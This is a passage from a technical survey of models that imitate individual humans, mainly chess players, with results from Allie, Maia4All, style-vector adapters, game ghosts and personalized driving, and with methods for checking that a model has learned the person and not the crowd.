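Zhang and colleagues tested this with Allie, whose network has three outputs, or heads. One gives the probability of each move, with resignation counted as a move. Another predicts how many seconds the player will think, and the last predicts the result, from −1 for a Black win to 1 for a White win. For each move in the training data, the loss is

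−ln p(move) + (predicted time − actual time)² + (predicted result − actual result)².

Allie learned all of this from human games, with no engine evaluations. Its predictions of game results correlated with the actual results about as closely as Stockfish's evaluations did. It also resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human player resigned, and in only 0.1% of the others.

Allie's search takes τ from the move head and the values from the result head. The number of tries is the time head's predicted thinking time multiplied by a constant, rounded down. Zhang and colleagues set the constant so that Allie averaged 50 tries per move. If predicted times averaged five seconds, the constant would be 10, so a one-second recapture would get 10 tries and a 20-second decision would get 200.

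They then put four versions of Allie and the original Maia networks on Lichess, where the programs played 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people. They grouped the opponents into 200-point rating bands and estimated each program's rating against each band. The gap is the difference between that estimate and the opponents' average rating.

| Program | Average gap | Largest gap | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
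|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (network closest to the opponent's rating) | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, sampling | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, likeliest move | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, 50 tries on every move | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, tries based on thinking time | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

An average gap of 49 points is small, since it raises the stronger side's expected score only from 50% to 57%. Sampling alone worked well against 1100-rated players, and adding search made Allie slightly too strong for them. But sampling alone scored only 11% against players rated above 2400.

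The version that always played the most likely move was set to a rating of 2500 against every opponent, so its average gap isn't comparable with the others. But it lost 75% of its games against players rated above 2400, so removing random errors was not enough to make Allie an expert.

Overall move-matching accuracy barely reflected these differences in strength, so it would have given a developer almost no basis for choosing among the three versions. Both kinds of search raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. Yet against 2500-rated players, the version with the flexible budget performed 392 rating points better than the sampling version and 210 points better than the version with a fixed budget.

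Players surveyed after playing Allie often complained that it blundered late in the game. Zhang and colleagues point out that its move predictions were more accurate near the end. Both can be true, because a wrong prediction lowers accuracy by the same amount whether it is harmless or loses the queen. The players also knew they were facing a bot, which may have affected what they noticed.

Another complaint was that Allie sometimes thought for a long time when there was only one reasonable move. Allie predicts a single thinking time for the whole position. Dziwniel and Lu's model predicts a time for each possible move, so it can predict a short time for a forced recapture and a long one for a risky sacrifice. Its average error for the moves actually played was 2.33 seconds, which rose to 3.75 seconds when Dziwniel and Lu removed the part of the model that depends on the move.

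### Using an engine to check human moves

Allie's search relies on values learned from human games. The program in *Matilda* gets them from an engine instead. The medium-sized Maia-3 first proposes its 16 likeliest moves, which almost always include the one the person played, even for players rated above 3000. Stockfish scores each of them, and a small network then adjusts Maia-3's predictions:

p(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(δ(a)),

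where τ is Maia-3's policy and δ(a) is the learned adjustment. Human-regularized search has the same form, with δ(a) fixed at Q(a)/λ. Because Matilda learns δ from the moves people chose, an engine's score can count for a lot in one position and very little in another.

In blitz games by players rated above 3000, Matilda raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1% and lowered log loss by 18.5%. Log loss improved by less than 1% for players rated 2500 to 2800, and essentially not at all for those below 2500. But Matilda had no engine scores for anyone below 2500, or for blitz games by players below 2800, so these results don't show whether the scores would help predict weaker players. In a fairer comparison, between two versions that differed only in whether they received the scores, the scores lowered log loss by 2.3% for players rated 2800–2900 and by 9.6% for those above 3000.

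In the Go experiments, engine evidence made almost no difference to predictions of strong amateurs, but it improved log loss by 1.8% for professional games from 2014–15 and 2.2% for those from 2025. The earlier professional games mostly predate strong Go programs, so the gain is unlikely to come only from players memorizing computer moves.

The chess result for the very top players warrants some caution. Before filtering, at least three-quarters of the data for ratings above 3000 came from accounts that Lichess labels as bots or has flagged for breaking its rules. *Matilda* excludes these accounts, which leaves 105 players in the test. If any of them secretly used an engine, their moves would be easier to predict for a model with access to engine scores. The tests also measure only prediction, so they don't show whether Matilda would be an even match for the players it predicts.

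### Three models on the same games

Marcus compared three recent models on Lichess games from September 2026, which none of them had trained on. Two were Maia-3 and Allie 2.0, a much larger successor to Allie. Marcus built the third, Chessbook-1, which plays the training games on Marcus's chess site. The accuracy figures below come from 28,000 blitz positions without time scrambles, and the grades are on Marcus's scale from 0 to 100.

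| | Chessbook-1 | Maia-3 | Allie 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 199 million | 79 million | 5.6 billion |
| Move-matching accuracy in blitz | 57.3% | 57.3% | 57.5% |
| Average probability given to the human move | 27.3% | 27.6% | 27.9% |
| Grade for matching strength | 81 | 56 | 48 |
| Grade for play in time scrambles | 84 | 57 | 99 |
| Grade for predicting thinking time | 98 | does not predict it | 73 |

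The three models are statistically tied in how accurately they predict human moves in blitz games. On 30,000 positions from games at all speeds, Allie 2.0 was about one percentage point more accurate than the others in most rating bands. But it received the lowest grade for matching human strength, because its playing level drifts away from the target at both low and high ratings. Maia-3 plays too strongly at low ratings.

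The grades are weaker evidence than the accuracy figures, since Marcus designed the scale and has a product to promote. Allie 2.0's grade doesn't contradict the original Allie's 49-point gap, because the two are different models and were tested differently. Zhang and colleagues measured the original's strength in games, with search, whereas Marcus compared the probabilities that the models gave to legal moves with what people played, using Stockfish to score the moves.

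Dziwniel and Lu's results support the finding about time scrambles. Compared with the engine's best choice, people lost an average of 0.60 pawns per move with more than half their time left, and 1.36 pawns with less than 5% left. Their model without clock information blundered less often than people did in time trouble and played more weakly than they did when there was plenty of time.

To check that the clock made the difference, the researchers gave the clock-aware model the same time-trouble positions but changed the inputs to show plenty of time. Its blunder rate fell from 11.4% to 9.0%. The clock also affects how fast a bot should move. People in severe time trouble took 1.2 seconds per move on average, and the clock-aware model predicted 1.3. The model without the clock predicted 3.1 seconds, so a bot that followed its predictions would take more than twice as long as a person in the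 same situation.

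## Fitting a model to one person's record

Researchers should choose how much of a population model to adjust for one person based mainly on the length of that person's record. They can retrain every weight in the network for a player with thousands of recorded games, but with only 20 games, it works better to keep the weights fixed and change only the short list of numbers that represents the player.

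### Thousands of games: retrain the whole network

In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) fitted a separate model to each of 400 Lichess players. Each player had at least 20,000 games, and 19 had more than 40,000. The players' ratings averaged between 1000 and 2000 and had stayed fairly steady. The researchers randomly assigned 80% of each player's games to training, 10% to checking progress during training and 10% to the final test. They used games from December 2020 as a separate test on later play.

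The researchers developed the method on a separate group of 96 players. Developers often freeze some of a network's layers when fine-tuning it, leaving those weights unchanged, but here freezing lowered accuracy. Starting from random weights instead of Maia's also lowered it. The choice of starting network among the nine Maia networks hardly affected accuracy, so they used the 1900 network for everyone, including players rated 1100. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, had a much larger effect. For players with 10,000 games, the best rate gave 57.8% accuracy. A rate ten times higher gave 50.7%, below the 53.5% from the original Maia network closest to the player's rating.

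On the 400 players, the individual models beat the closest Maia network by four to five percentage points on average. That network already reflects the player's skill level, so most of the gain should come from personal habits. The individual models were also better at predicting moves of every quality, from the best move to serious blunders. The researchers ran the same method on smaller groups of players with shorter records:

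| Games played (at least) | Median games in the training set | Closest Maia network | Individual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,176 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 2,432 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 5,081 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 7,587 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 30,000 | 10,292 | 52.0% | 56.7% |
| 40,000 | 13,116 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

For players with about 1,000 games, fine-tuning made the predictions three points worse. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which a model learns chance details of its training examples as well as the patterns behind them. Their training schedule makes this plausible. It ran for 30,000 steps of about 250 positions each, or 7.5 million positions. At roughly 40 positions per game, a training set of 1,176 games has about 47,000 positions, so the network would see each one about 160 times, compared with about 14 times for a set of 13,116 games. The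 researchers had chosen their settings using players with at least 10,000 games, so a shorter training run might have done less harm to predictions for players with fewer games.

The method did not bring the same gains in early attempts to model grandmasters. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest this is because the strongest players' moves are so close to optimal that ordinary engines already predict them well.

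The individual models could also identify players, although nobody had trained them to do so. The researchers took a set of games by an unknown member of the group, ran all 400 models on the moves, and picked the model that matched the most. With 100 games, this method identified the right player 98% of the time, compared with 0.25% for a random guess. When they used only the player's blunders, accuracy rose slightly to 98.9%.

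A lead of a few points is enough for this because it adds up over many moves. One hundred games contain about 4,000 positions. If the right model matches 55% of the moves and a wrong one matches 50%, the right model gets about 2,200 and the wrong one 2,000. Chance typically shifts each total by only about 32. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also derived a guarantee. If wrong models are right with probability p, which is at least one half, and the right model with probability p(1 + ε), then the right model wins against all n − 1 others with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of moves m satisfies

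m > (24/ε²) [ln n + ln(1/δ)].

With n = 400, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, that comes to just under 20,000 moves, or about 500 games. The formula assumes that predictions on different moves are independent. It is also conservative by design, so in practice far fewer games were enough.

### Twenty games: change only the player's embedding

Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played 5,000 games, which would take about 1,000 hours. *Learning to Imitate with Less* describes Maia4All, a method for players with fewer games. It represents each player by an embedding of 128 numbers inside Maia-2, and it adjusts only those numbers for a new player.

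Doing this directly with the original Maia-2 gains little. Its network has only worked with 11 skill embeddings, so it responds to differences in skill but not to differences between players of similar skill. Maia4All therefore begins with an enrichment step. The developers chose the 100 most active blitz players in each rating category as prototypes and gave each one a personal embedding, initially a copy of the embedding for that player's category. They then trained the embeddings and the rest of the network together to predict the prototypes' moves. Because the network now had to distinguish 1,100 people, its predictions became more sensitive to the embedding.

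The next step is to compare the newcomer with the prototypes, using a separate matching network. This network takes a set of moves, each shown as the board before and after, and estimates the probability that each prototype played them. It trains on the prototypes' games, where the right answer is known. Picking a name from a fixed list is easier than predicting a move, so the matching network needs little data. From about 20 games, it picked the right prototype out of 1,100 in 89% of tests. For a newcomer, who isn't on the list, the probabilities measure which prototypes play most similarly.

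Maia4All then averages the embeddings of the closest matches, weighted by those probabilities. If the newcomer looks 60% like one prototype and 40% like another, the starting embedding is 0.6 times the first plus 0.4 times the second. Finally, training adjusts this embedding e to minimize the log loss on the newcomer's own N moves:

L(e) = −(1/N) Σ log P(aᵢ | sᵢ; φ′, e).

Here φ′ denotes all the enriched network's other weights, which stay frozen. The enrichment step minimizes the same loss over the prototypes' moves, but updates both the embeddings and the network's weights.

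*Learning to Imitate with Less* tests this on 110 players who were not prototypes, using 2,048 later positions from each. The table shows move-matching accuracy after fitting on 20 games and on 500.

| Method | 20 games | 500 games |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 without fitting | 51.46% | 51.46% |
| Maia-2, embedding adjusted | 51.89% | 51.95% |
| Enriched network, starting from the player's rating | 52.49% | 53.08% |
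| Enriched network, starting from similar prototypes (Maia4All) | 53.22% | 53.65% |
| The same, with all weights adjusted | 52.97% | 53.95% |

The best choice depends on the amount of data, as the last two rows show. Adjusting all the weights is slightly worse than adjusting only the embedding with 20 games and slightly better with 500, though it requires storing a whole network for each player.

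Matching a newcomer to similar prototypes achieves little by itself. Before any adjustment to the newcomer's games, the enriched network reached 50.08% when it started from the player's rating, which is worse than plain Maia-2, and 51.67% when it started from similar prototypes. Most of Maia4All's lead over Maia-2 therefore appears only after that adjustment, although a good starting point makes the adjustment work better.

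With 20 games from a player, Maia4All gains 1.8 points over its population model, the same as the 2022 individual models gained for players with at least 5,000 games. *Learning to Imitate with Less* concludes that the new method needs 250 times less data. However, the two results come from different players and starting models, and the ratio would be about 120 using the earlier group's median training set of 2,432 games. The reduction applies only to the new player being modeled. Maia4All still needs long records from 1,100 prototype players, and it became less accurate when the developers drew them all from one part of the rating scale. These requirements make it hard to use in a new field where nobody has a long record yet.

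The method also had modest success with writing. The developers used 100 prolific authors as prototypes for a language model, then fitted the model to 30 other authors, using 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from each. Starting from similar authors improved the predictions for 22 of the 30 and worsened them for eight.

Later work has fitted one vector per person for elite chess players. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) gave past champions their own embeddings in Maia-2, and *Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) did something similar for eight current grandmasters, using a frozen network.

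### Style vectors shared by thousands of players

An embedding can only change what goes into the network. Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, let each person's vector change the network's weights, but built the changes from parts that all players share. Each part is an adapter, a small adjustment to one of the network's weight matrices. If the original matrix is W₀, the matrix for player p is

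W_p = W₀ + A_p B_pᵀ, where A_p = Σ α_{p,i} Aᵢ and B_p = Σ α_{p,i} Bᵢ.

Each pair Aᵢ, Bᵢ is one of 32 shared adapters. The matrices A and B are long and thin, so they contain far fewer numbers than W₀. The weights α_{p,i} add up to 1 and determine the player's mixture of adapters, such as 70% of one and 30% of another. Players with different habits get different mixtures. The full version divides each adapter into eight blocks and mixes each block separately, so a player's style vector has 32 × 8 = 256 numbers.

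Training on one player's games improves adapters that similar players also use. For a new player, Omi and colleagues freeze the adapters and learn only the 256 numbers, typically from 100 games. On the 400 players from the 2022 study, the shared model came within one percentage point of separately fine-tuned networks across a wide range of record lengths. It took 12 to 13 seconds of processor time per player, compared with about 20 minutes for the separate networks.

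Omi and colleagues then scaled the method to 47,864 chess players with 244 million games between them. Style vectors raised average accuracy from the base model's 54.4% to 59.0%. The base model receives the board but no rating, so part of this gain may come from learning how strong each player is. The gain therefore isn't directly comparable with the four to five points in the 2022 study.

Omi and colleagues also applied the method to Rocket League, a video game in which players drive rocket-powered cars to hit a ball into a goal. From the position and speed of the ball and both cars, the model predicts the player's throttle, steering, jumping and other controls. A prediction counts as correct only if every control is right, and there are 1,944 possible combinations. Style vectors for 2,000 players, with 100 games each, raised accuracy from 53.1% to 56.1%. The recordings did not include the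 controls that players use in the air, so they had to estimate these from the physics of the car's movement and train the model to predict the estimates.

The vectors seem to capture something stable about each person. When Omi and colleagues split one player's games into separate subsets and fitted a vector to each, those vectors were much more alike than vectors from different players. Mixing a weak player's vector with a strong player's produced a model of intermediate strength.

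### Racing games, fighting games and cars

For years, some video game companies have sold games with computer opponents modeled on individual players. In Microsoft's Forza racing series, these opponents were called Drivatars. A player trained an early Drivatar by driving set maneuvers, such as braking hard for a hairpin, according to Guinness World Records' *Most advanced AI drivers in a videogame*. A neural network on the player's console learned the player's racing lines, Dexerto reported. With Forza Motorsport 5, the system moved to Microsoft's servers and began learning from all players as well as the individual, according to Xbox Wire's *Forza Horizon 2*. In the off-road game Forza Horizon 2, the system gave more weight to aggression and willingness to take shortcuts, and less to precise braking.

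The 2023 Forza Motorsport stopped using AI opponents that imitated individual players. Wccftech (2023) reported that these opponents, called Drivatars, had copied unsafe drivers as well as safe ones, which could fill a race with crashes. The developers trained the new opponents to drive fast and kept only the cosmetic designs of players' cars and driver suits.

The fighting game Killer Instinct builds its Shadows from matches that players choose to save. Players train a separate Shadow for each character they use, and the game also sorts the data by opposing character. In GamesRadar's *Thought Shao Kahn was tough?*, an engineer on the game says that everything a Shadow does is something its player has done before. Neal's official guide, *Shadow Training Manual, V1.0*, gives a largely similar account, which resembles looking up recorded actions more than training a network. The more often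 a player records an action, the more often the Shadow uses it, and this includes mistakes such as dropped combos.

Bandai Namco's *TEKKEN 8* page describes similar opponents, called ghosts, which become more accurate the more their player fights. The ghosts learn from online matches and from fights in the game's Arcade Quest mode, according to Siliconera. None of these accounts gives an accuracy figure, so they don't show how closely the systems copy anyone.

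In *Driving Like Yourself*, a study of personalized driving, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded 50 people driving in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person made 20 runs over four one-kilometer routes, which gave about an hour of data per driver. The researchers then fine-tuned only the last part of a general driving model, the part that outputs the car's path, to match the driver on ten measures of style. *NDST* (2024) leaves the general model unchanged and adds a small block for each driver, trained on that driver's recordings.

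Dong and colleagues scored similarity by comparing the distributions of the style measures, with higher scores for closer matches. Fine-tuning raised the average similarity between the model and its driver only from 0.665 to 0.680. Two runs by the same driver scored 0.941 and runs by different drivers scored 0.681, so the fitted model was about as similar to its driver as a different driver was. In a separate study, about three-quarters of participants preferred the fitted model to the original. But fine-tuning also raised the model's general driving score from 58 to 70, so participants may have preferred the fitted model just because it drove better.

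It's also unclear whether passengers want a close copy of their own driving. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some studies suggest people want a car to drive as they do, while others found that participants all preferred a more defensive style.

### When the record misleads

A long record makes overfitting less likely, but it can mislead in other ways. Memorized openings are one problem, especially for identification. With ten games per player, the 2022 models identified the right player 86% of the time using all moves, but only 47% without the first ten half-moves of each game, five of which were the player's own. With 100 games, leaving out the first 30 half-moves reduced the rate from 98% to 55%.

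But memorized openings don't explain the whole gain in predicting moves. By half-move 30, only 0.02% of test positions had appeared in the training data, yet the individual models still clearly outperformed the population models.

People also change. Suppose a player chose one opening in 80% of the first 3,000 games but only 20% of the next 1,000. Over the whole record, the rate is 65%. If the player continues at 20%, a model that predicts 65% has a log loss of 0.93, worse than the 0.69 from predicting 50%. Fitting the model to only the latest 1,000 games would give 0.50, but it would discard three-quarters of the data, some of which may still help predict other choices.

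Most of this research treats a player's style as fixed, as Omi and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest fitting separate vectors for different periods or phases of the game, although each vector would then have less data. Maia4All's prototypes use only games from 2023, as a compromise between long records and recent ones. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on the December 2020 games, but this is a mild test because the training data ran up to the month before and the researchers had picked players whose ratings were steady.

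A record may also contain nothing about the situation the model has to predict. The chess models can then use what they learned from other players, but a Shadow has much less to fall back on. In Neal's example, if every recorded opponent blocked a certain overhead attack, the Shadow has data on how its player continues after a block but not on which combo to use when the attack lands. If it has fewer than three matches against a character, the game fills the gap with data from fights against another character, and the Shadow no longer fights quite like its player. A software update can create the same problem by changing the game. According to Street Fighter 6 patch notes reproduced by Perfectly Nintendo, the computer opponents in the game's V-Rival mode may not handle the newest techniques until they have learned the new version.

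A player who tries to fill such gaps can make the record less accurate. Neal warns against asking a friend to land combos so that the Shadow can practice breaking them, because the Shadow will learn to stand still and get hit.

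## Checking that the model has learned the person and not the crowd

A model of one player can predict most of that player's moves without having learned anything specific to them, because players of similar strength make many of the same choices. Several tests help show whether a model has learned about the person or only about the crowd, but it can pass any one of them for the wrong reason.

### Later games and a strong baseline

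An evaluator would first measure accuracy and log loss on games the model has not seen, preferably games played after the ones it trained on. If training and test games come from the same weeks, a model can score well by picking up an opening the player was trying out that month. *Matilda* trained on the first 85% of each player's record and tested on the last 15%. It also left out of the training data every case where the player made the same move in the same position as in the test data. This keeps a model from scoring well by recall, but it also hides real habits, since people do repeat themselves.

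The next step is to subtract the score of the best available population model. The choice of baseline matters a lot. In their study of 400 players, McIlroy-Young and colleagues report a perplexity of 1.95 for the individual models after the opening, compared with 2.15 for Maia's 1900 network. (A perplexity can't be below 1, and they give 0.92 for the opening, so these figures are probably log losses in bits, which would make the true perplexities about 3.9 and 4.4.) But they used the 1900 network as the baseline even for players rated 1100, so some of the gap may reflect skill rather than personal habits.

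*Matilda* uses a harder baseline, a program that already receives the player's rating, the last eight positions, the time control and, for the strongest players, engine scores. Adding a personal style vector lowered log loss by only another 0.41% for players rated above 2500. That gain is small but well outside the margin of error, which is about 0.05 points.

### How predictable is the person?

A gain of four percentage points means more if only ten were available. Suppose one player faces the invented position with the check on different days, and captures with the queen 60% of the time, blocks with the bishop 25% and steps aside 15%. If a model has no information that distinguishes those days, it can't be right more than 60% of the time. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) defines irreducible error as the error that remains under the best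 possible rule for the available information. Better information, such as the time left on the clock, can lower that error.

Survey researchers estimate a person's consistency by asking the same questions twice, often two weeks apart, and measuring the share of answers that stay the same. They then divide the model's accuracy by that share. If a model matches 60% of a person's answers and the person repeats 75% of them, the normalized score is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. A model could score nearly as high without using any information about the individual. If predicting the most common answer for everyone matches 56% of answers, that crowd baseline has a normalized score of 0.56 / 0.75, or about 0.75.

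Completeness, the measure that Fudenberg and colleagues propose, avoids this problem by counting only the improvement over a naive rule:

completeness = (E_naive − E_model) / (E_naive − E_best),

where each E is an expected error. With the crowd baseline as the naive rule and the person's own consistency as the best achievable score, the errors are 0.44, 0.40 and 0.25. The result is 0.04 / 0.19, or 21%, so the model has learned about a fifth of what there was to learn beyond the crowd. The naive rule has to be a strong one. If it were random guessing with 35% accuracy, the same model would be 63% complete.

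The example is close to real survey data. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* that 1,052 Americans repeated 79.5% of their answers after two weeks, and that the most common answer to each question matched 59.3% of their answers. A crowd baseline would therefore also have a normalized score of 0.75 on this data.

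Scores that give partial credit can exaggerate a model's skill in the same way. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports 19 studies of digital twins, which are language models given data about one person to answer as that person would. It defines accuracy as 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the width of the answer scale. A twin that always chose the middle of the scale would always score at least 0.5.

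A model's accuracy can also exceed a person's test-retest consistency. The chess player above would make the same choice on two days only 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 44.5% of the time, yet a model that always predicts the capture would be right 60% of the time, giving it a normalized score of 1.35. Consistency can also change for reasons unrelated to predictability, rising if people remember their first answers and falling if they change their minds.

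Chess researchers can rarely measure a player's consistency directly, because most positions occur only once. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the best achievable score from what people did in earlier cases of exactly the same situation, which works only if each situation recurs many times. In chess, an evaluator can therefore measure how much better a model of one player predicts than a model of the crowd, but not how much more it could have improved.

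### Trying another person's model

Fine-tuning on a player's games can improve predictions for reasons that have nothing to do with that player. For example, the original Maia networks learned from a mixture of time formats, but the 400 players' games were all blitz, so training on anyone's blitz games might have helped. The wrong-person control checks for this by running player B's model on player A's games. If B's model predicts A's moves as well as A's own model does, the improvement didn't come from learning how A in particular plays.

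The individual models predicted other players' moves worse than the unadapted Maia networks did, so a general improvement in prediction can't explain their success with their own players. In tests on 100 games, a player's own model matched more of the player's moves than any of the other 399 models 94.5% of the time, even when the first ten half-moves of each game were excluded.

A control like this can also show how much of a gain is shared across people. Hanna used two methods to fit the eight grandmasters in *Amadeus*. One replaces the network's rating embedding with a vector of 128 numbers for each player. The player's own vector lowered log loss by 0.0068 compared with the unpersonalized network, but another grandmaster's vector also lowered it, by about 0.0024 on average. So about a third of the gain came from something the grandmasters have in common. The other method uses a style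 vector to re-rank the network's five most likely moves. With this method, the player's own vector lowered log loss by 0.0093, and another player's vector raised it by 0.011.

Under both methods, each player's own vector was the best of the eight for that player. But Hanna also used the test positions to decide when to stop training, so this isn't a fully independent check. A change of 0.0068 is also very small, because it means the model gave the player's actual moves less than 1% more probability on average.

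*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) gives an example from survey research of a model that has learned the crowd. Two language models were given profiles of 14,000 Europeans and answered 15 questions about attitudes as each person. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers had a correlation of 0.59 with the estimated typical answer for the profile, but only 0.28 with the real person's answers. The real people's answers had a correlation of 0.44 with the typical answer, so the simulated people were more typical of their profiles than the real ones were. 0.44 is also roughly the highest correlation with the real answers that any forecast based on the profile alone could have achieved.

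A model can pass the wrong-person control by learning something as crude as how strong a player is. If A is rated 1200 and B is rated 1900, A's model may predict A's moves better than B's model does just because it plays worse chess. The best comparison is with somebody of similar strength who plays the same openings.

### Naming the player from the moves

A harder test is to identify a person among many candidates from their decisions alone, a task called behavioral stylometry. Models built to predict individual players' moves could also do this, with 98% accuracy among 400 players, but this required running every candidate's model on every move. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a faster system, adapted from a method for recognizing speakers by their voices.

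The system turns each of a player's moves, shown as the board before and after, into a list of 320 numbers. A transformer combines the moves from one game into a game vector of 512 numbers, and the average of a player's game vectors is the player vector. During training, the system compares each game vector y with the average vector c_k of every player k in a batch of 40:

S_k = w cos(y, c_k) + b,

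where the cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, and w and b are learned numbers. The loss for a game by player j is

−S_j + ln Σ exp(S_k).

Minimizing the loss pulls the vectors of a player's games together and pushes different players' vectors apart. When the system compares a game with its player's average, it leaves that game out of the average so that the game isn't compared with itself. To identify an unknown player, it averages the vectors of 100 of their games and picks the candidate whose 100 reference games have the closest average. It can also identify players who were not in its training data.

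The researchers compared this with a much simpler method, which only counts which moves a player makes in a window of five consecutive moves.

| Candidates | Moves used | Embedding system | Five-move count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,844 Lichess players with at least 10,000 games | whole game | 98% | 93% |
| The same players | after the first 15 moves | 86% | 24% |
| 41,184 Lichess players with at least 1,000 games | after the first 15 moves | 54% | 8% |
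| 2,157 top-ranked players from two sites | whole game | 55% | 65% |
| The same players | after the first 15 moves | 31% | 4% |

Neither chance nor differences in skill explain the results. Guessing at random among 2,844 players would be right 0.04% of the time, and the system still named 92.5% of players correctly in a pool of 522 who were all rated between 1900 and 1999.

The five-move count contains no knowledge of chess, yet it identifies 93% of active players from their openings and beats the embedding system on top-ranked players. High accuracy on whole games is therefore weak evidence that a system has learned how someone makes decisions. Testing without the openings doesn't fully solve the problem, because the later positions still depend on them. When the researchers also left the first 15 moves out of the training data, accuracy in a pool of 232 players fell from 99% to 39%. They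 also split individual players' games as White by whether they opened with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn. On average, the two groups of one player's games were as far apart as the games of two different players.

A system can also identify people without being able to predict their decisions. Using only moves after the first 15, the embedding system identified 95% of the 400 players and the individual models 55%, but the embedding system can't choose a move. The style vectors of Omi and colleagues can be used for both tasks. With 100 games per player, they identified 94.4% of the chess players tested from a pool of 47,864, and 86.7% of the Rocket League players from a pool of 2,000. Omi and colleagues compare their chess results with earlier ones that used whole games, so openings probably helped here too.

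A very small advantage in prediction can be enough to identify someone. In *Amadeus*, the vectors that replace the rating gave a player's own model an average advantage of 0.0044 in log loss per move over another player's model. That is too small to help anyone guess the next move, but over 4,000 moves, or about 100 games, it adds up to about 17, which means odds of tens of millions to one in favor of the right player.

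Outside games, people who know the target can act as judges. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, the Individual Turing Test, in which a volunteer's acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely each was to have come from the volunteer. Current methods failed when acquaintances were the judges but did far better when strangers were, so the result depends on how well the judges know the person. The paper also introduces the Personal Imitation Game, in which a machine competes against the target's friends to imitate the target more convincingly.

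### Comparing whole patterns of play

A faithful copy can score lower on accuracy than a program that always makes the same choice. In the invented position, the player captures with the queen 60% of the time, so a program that always does so matches the player 60% of the time. A perfect copy would vary its choice as the player does, and would match only 44.5% of the time. The copy would score higher on a measure that compares the two overall sets of choices.

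Sogliuzzo and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence for this. It compares each of two distributions, P and Q, with their average M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. The perfect copy scores 0 and the program that always captures scores 0.24.

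Because positions rarely recur, the researchers could not compare choices position by position. They represented each move by the boards before and after it, compressed each pair of boards into a point on a two-dimensional map, and divided the map into a 15-by-15 grid. They then compared the share of the player's moves that fell in each cell with the share of the model's.

They tested this on their Maia-2 embeddings for 16 chess champions of the 20th century, with and without a search of 100 tries per move.

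| | Move-matching accuracy | Divergence from the champion's training games |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 at its highest rating | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| With the champion's embedding | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| With the embedding and search | 26.3% | 0.101 |
| The champion's own test games | – | 0.046 |

Search made the model much worse at predicting individual moves but brought its overall pattern of play closer to the champion's. Sogliuzzo and colleagues suggest that search may favor the kinds of move the champion tended to make, even when the model misses the exact move. They also warn that part of the improvement may come from smoothing. Search and the compression of the boards could both make distributions look more alike without making the model more faithful to the champion's style.

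The measure distinguishes real champions, since the largest divergence between two sets of games by the same player was 0.069 and the smallest between different players was 0.101. But the models with search also had an average divergence of 0.101 from their champions, so a typical model was only about as close to its champion as the two most similar champions were to each other. The published comparison also doesn't compare each model with the other champions, so search may have made the models play more like champions in general.

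The loss of 19 points in accuracy is also suspiciously large. When Jacob and colleagues added search to the original Maia networks, even their least human-like setting lowered accuracy by less than four points. The grid can fail to show errors of this kind, because a model can have the right number of moves in each cell and still play many of them in the wrong positions.

### Letting models of real players meet

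All these tests compare a model with the record of the person it imitates. Hanna tested whether models of individuals could also predict what happens when two people meet. The eight players in *Amadeus*, who include Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, form 28 pairs. Hanna kept all 1,609 recorded games between them out of training, so the models learned each player's habits only from games against outsiders. Hanna also had to train the base network from scratch, without any games by the eight, because existing networks might already have learned from the games being predicted.

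Hanna trained the vectors that replace the rating separately for each player. The re-ranking method was trained on all eight players together, with a shared network for describing moves. Neither was trained on games between these players. The models then played 10,000 games for each pair in each of four conditions: both players personalized, only the first, only the second, or neither. In every condition, Stockfish scored the five most likely moves, and the program made the worse ones less likely to be played. This kept the play strong, but in tests on other games it also weakened the differences between players.

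Hanna compared the simulated and real games by total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

If a pair's real games split 30% wins, 50% draws and 20% losses, and their simulated games split 40%, 45% and 15%, the distance is ½ (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.10. For openings, the categories are families such as the Sicilian Defense. Some pairs had played only 25 recorded games, so even a perfect model would show some distance by chance. The last column estimates this chance distance for the personalized models.

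| Method and measure | Neither player personalized | Both personalized | Expected from small samples alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector replacing the rating, results | 0.164 | 0.150 | 0.107 |
| Vector replacing the rating, openings | 0.554 | 0.537 | 0.381 |
| Re-ranking, results | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.105 |
| Re-ranking, openings | 0.555 | 0.437 | 0.319 |

Each method mainly improved one thing. Replacing the rating brought the results closer to reality, and re-ranking brought the openings closer, in 27 of the 28 pairs. Hanna devised a combination of the two after seeing these figures, and it kept most of both gains.

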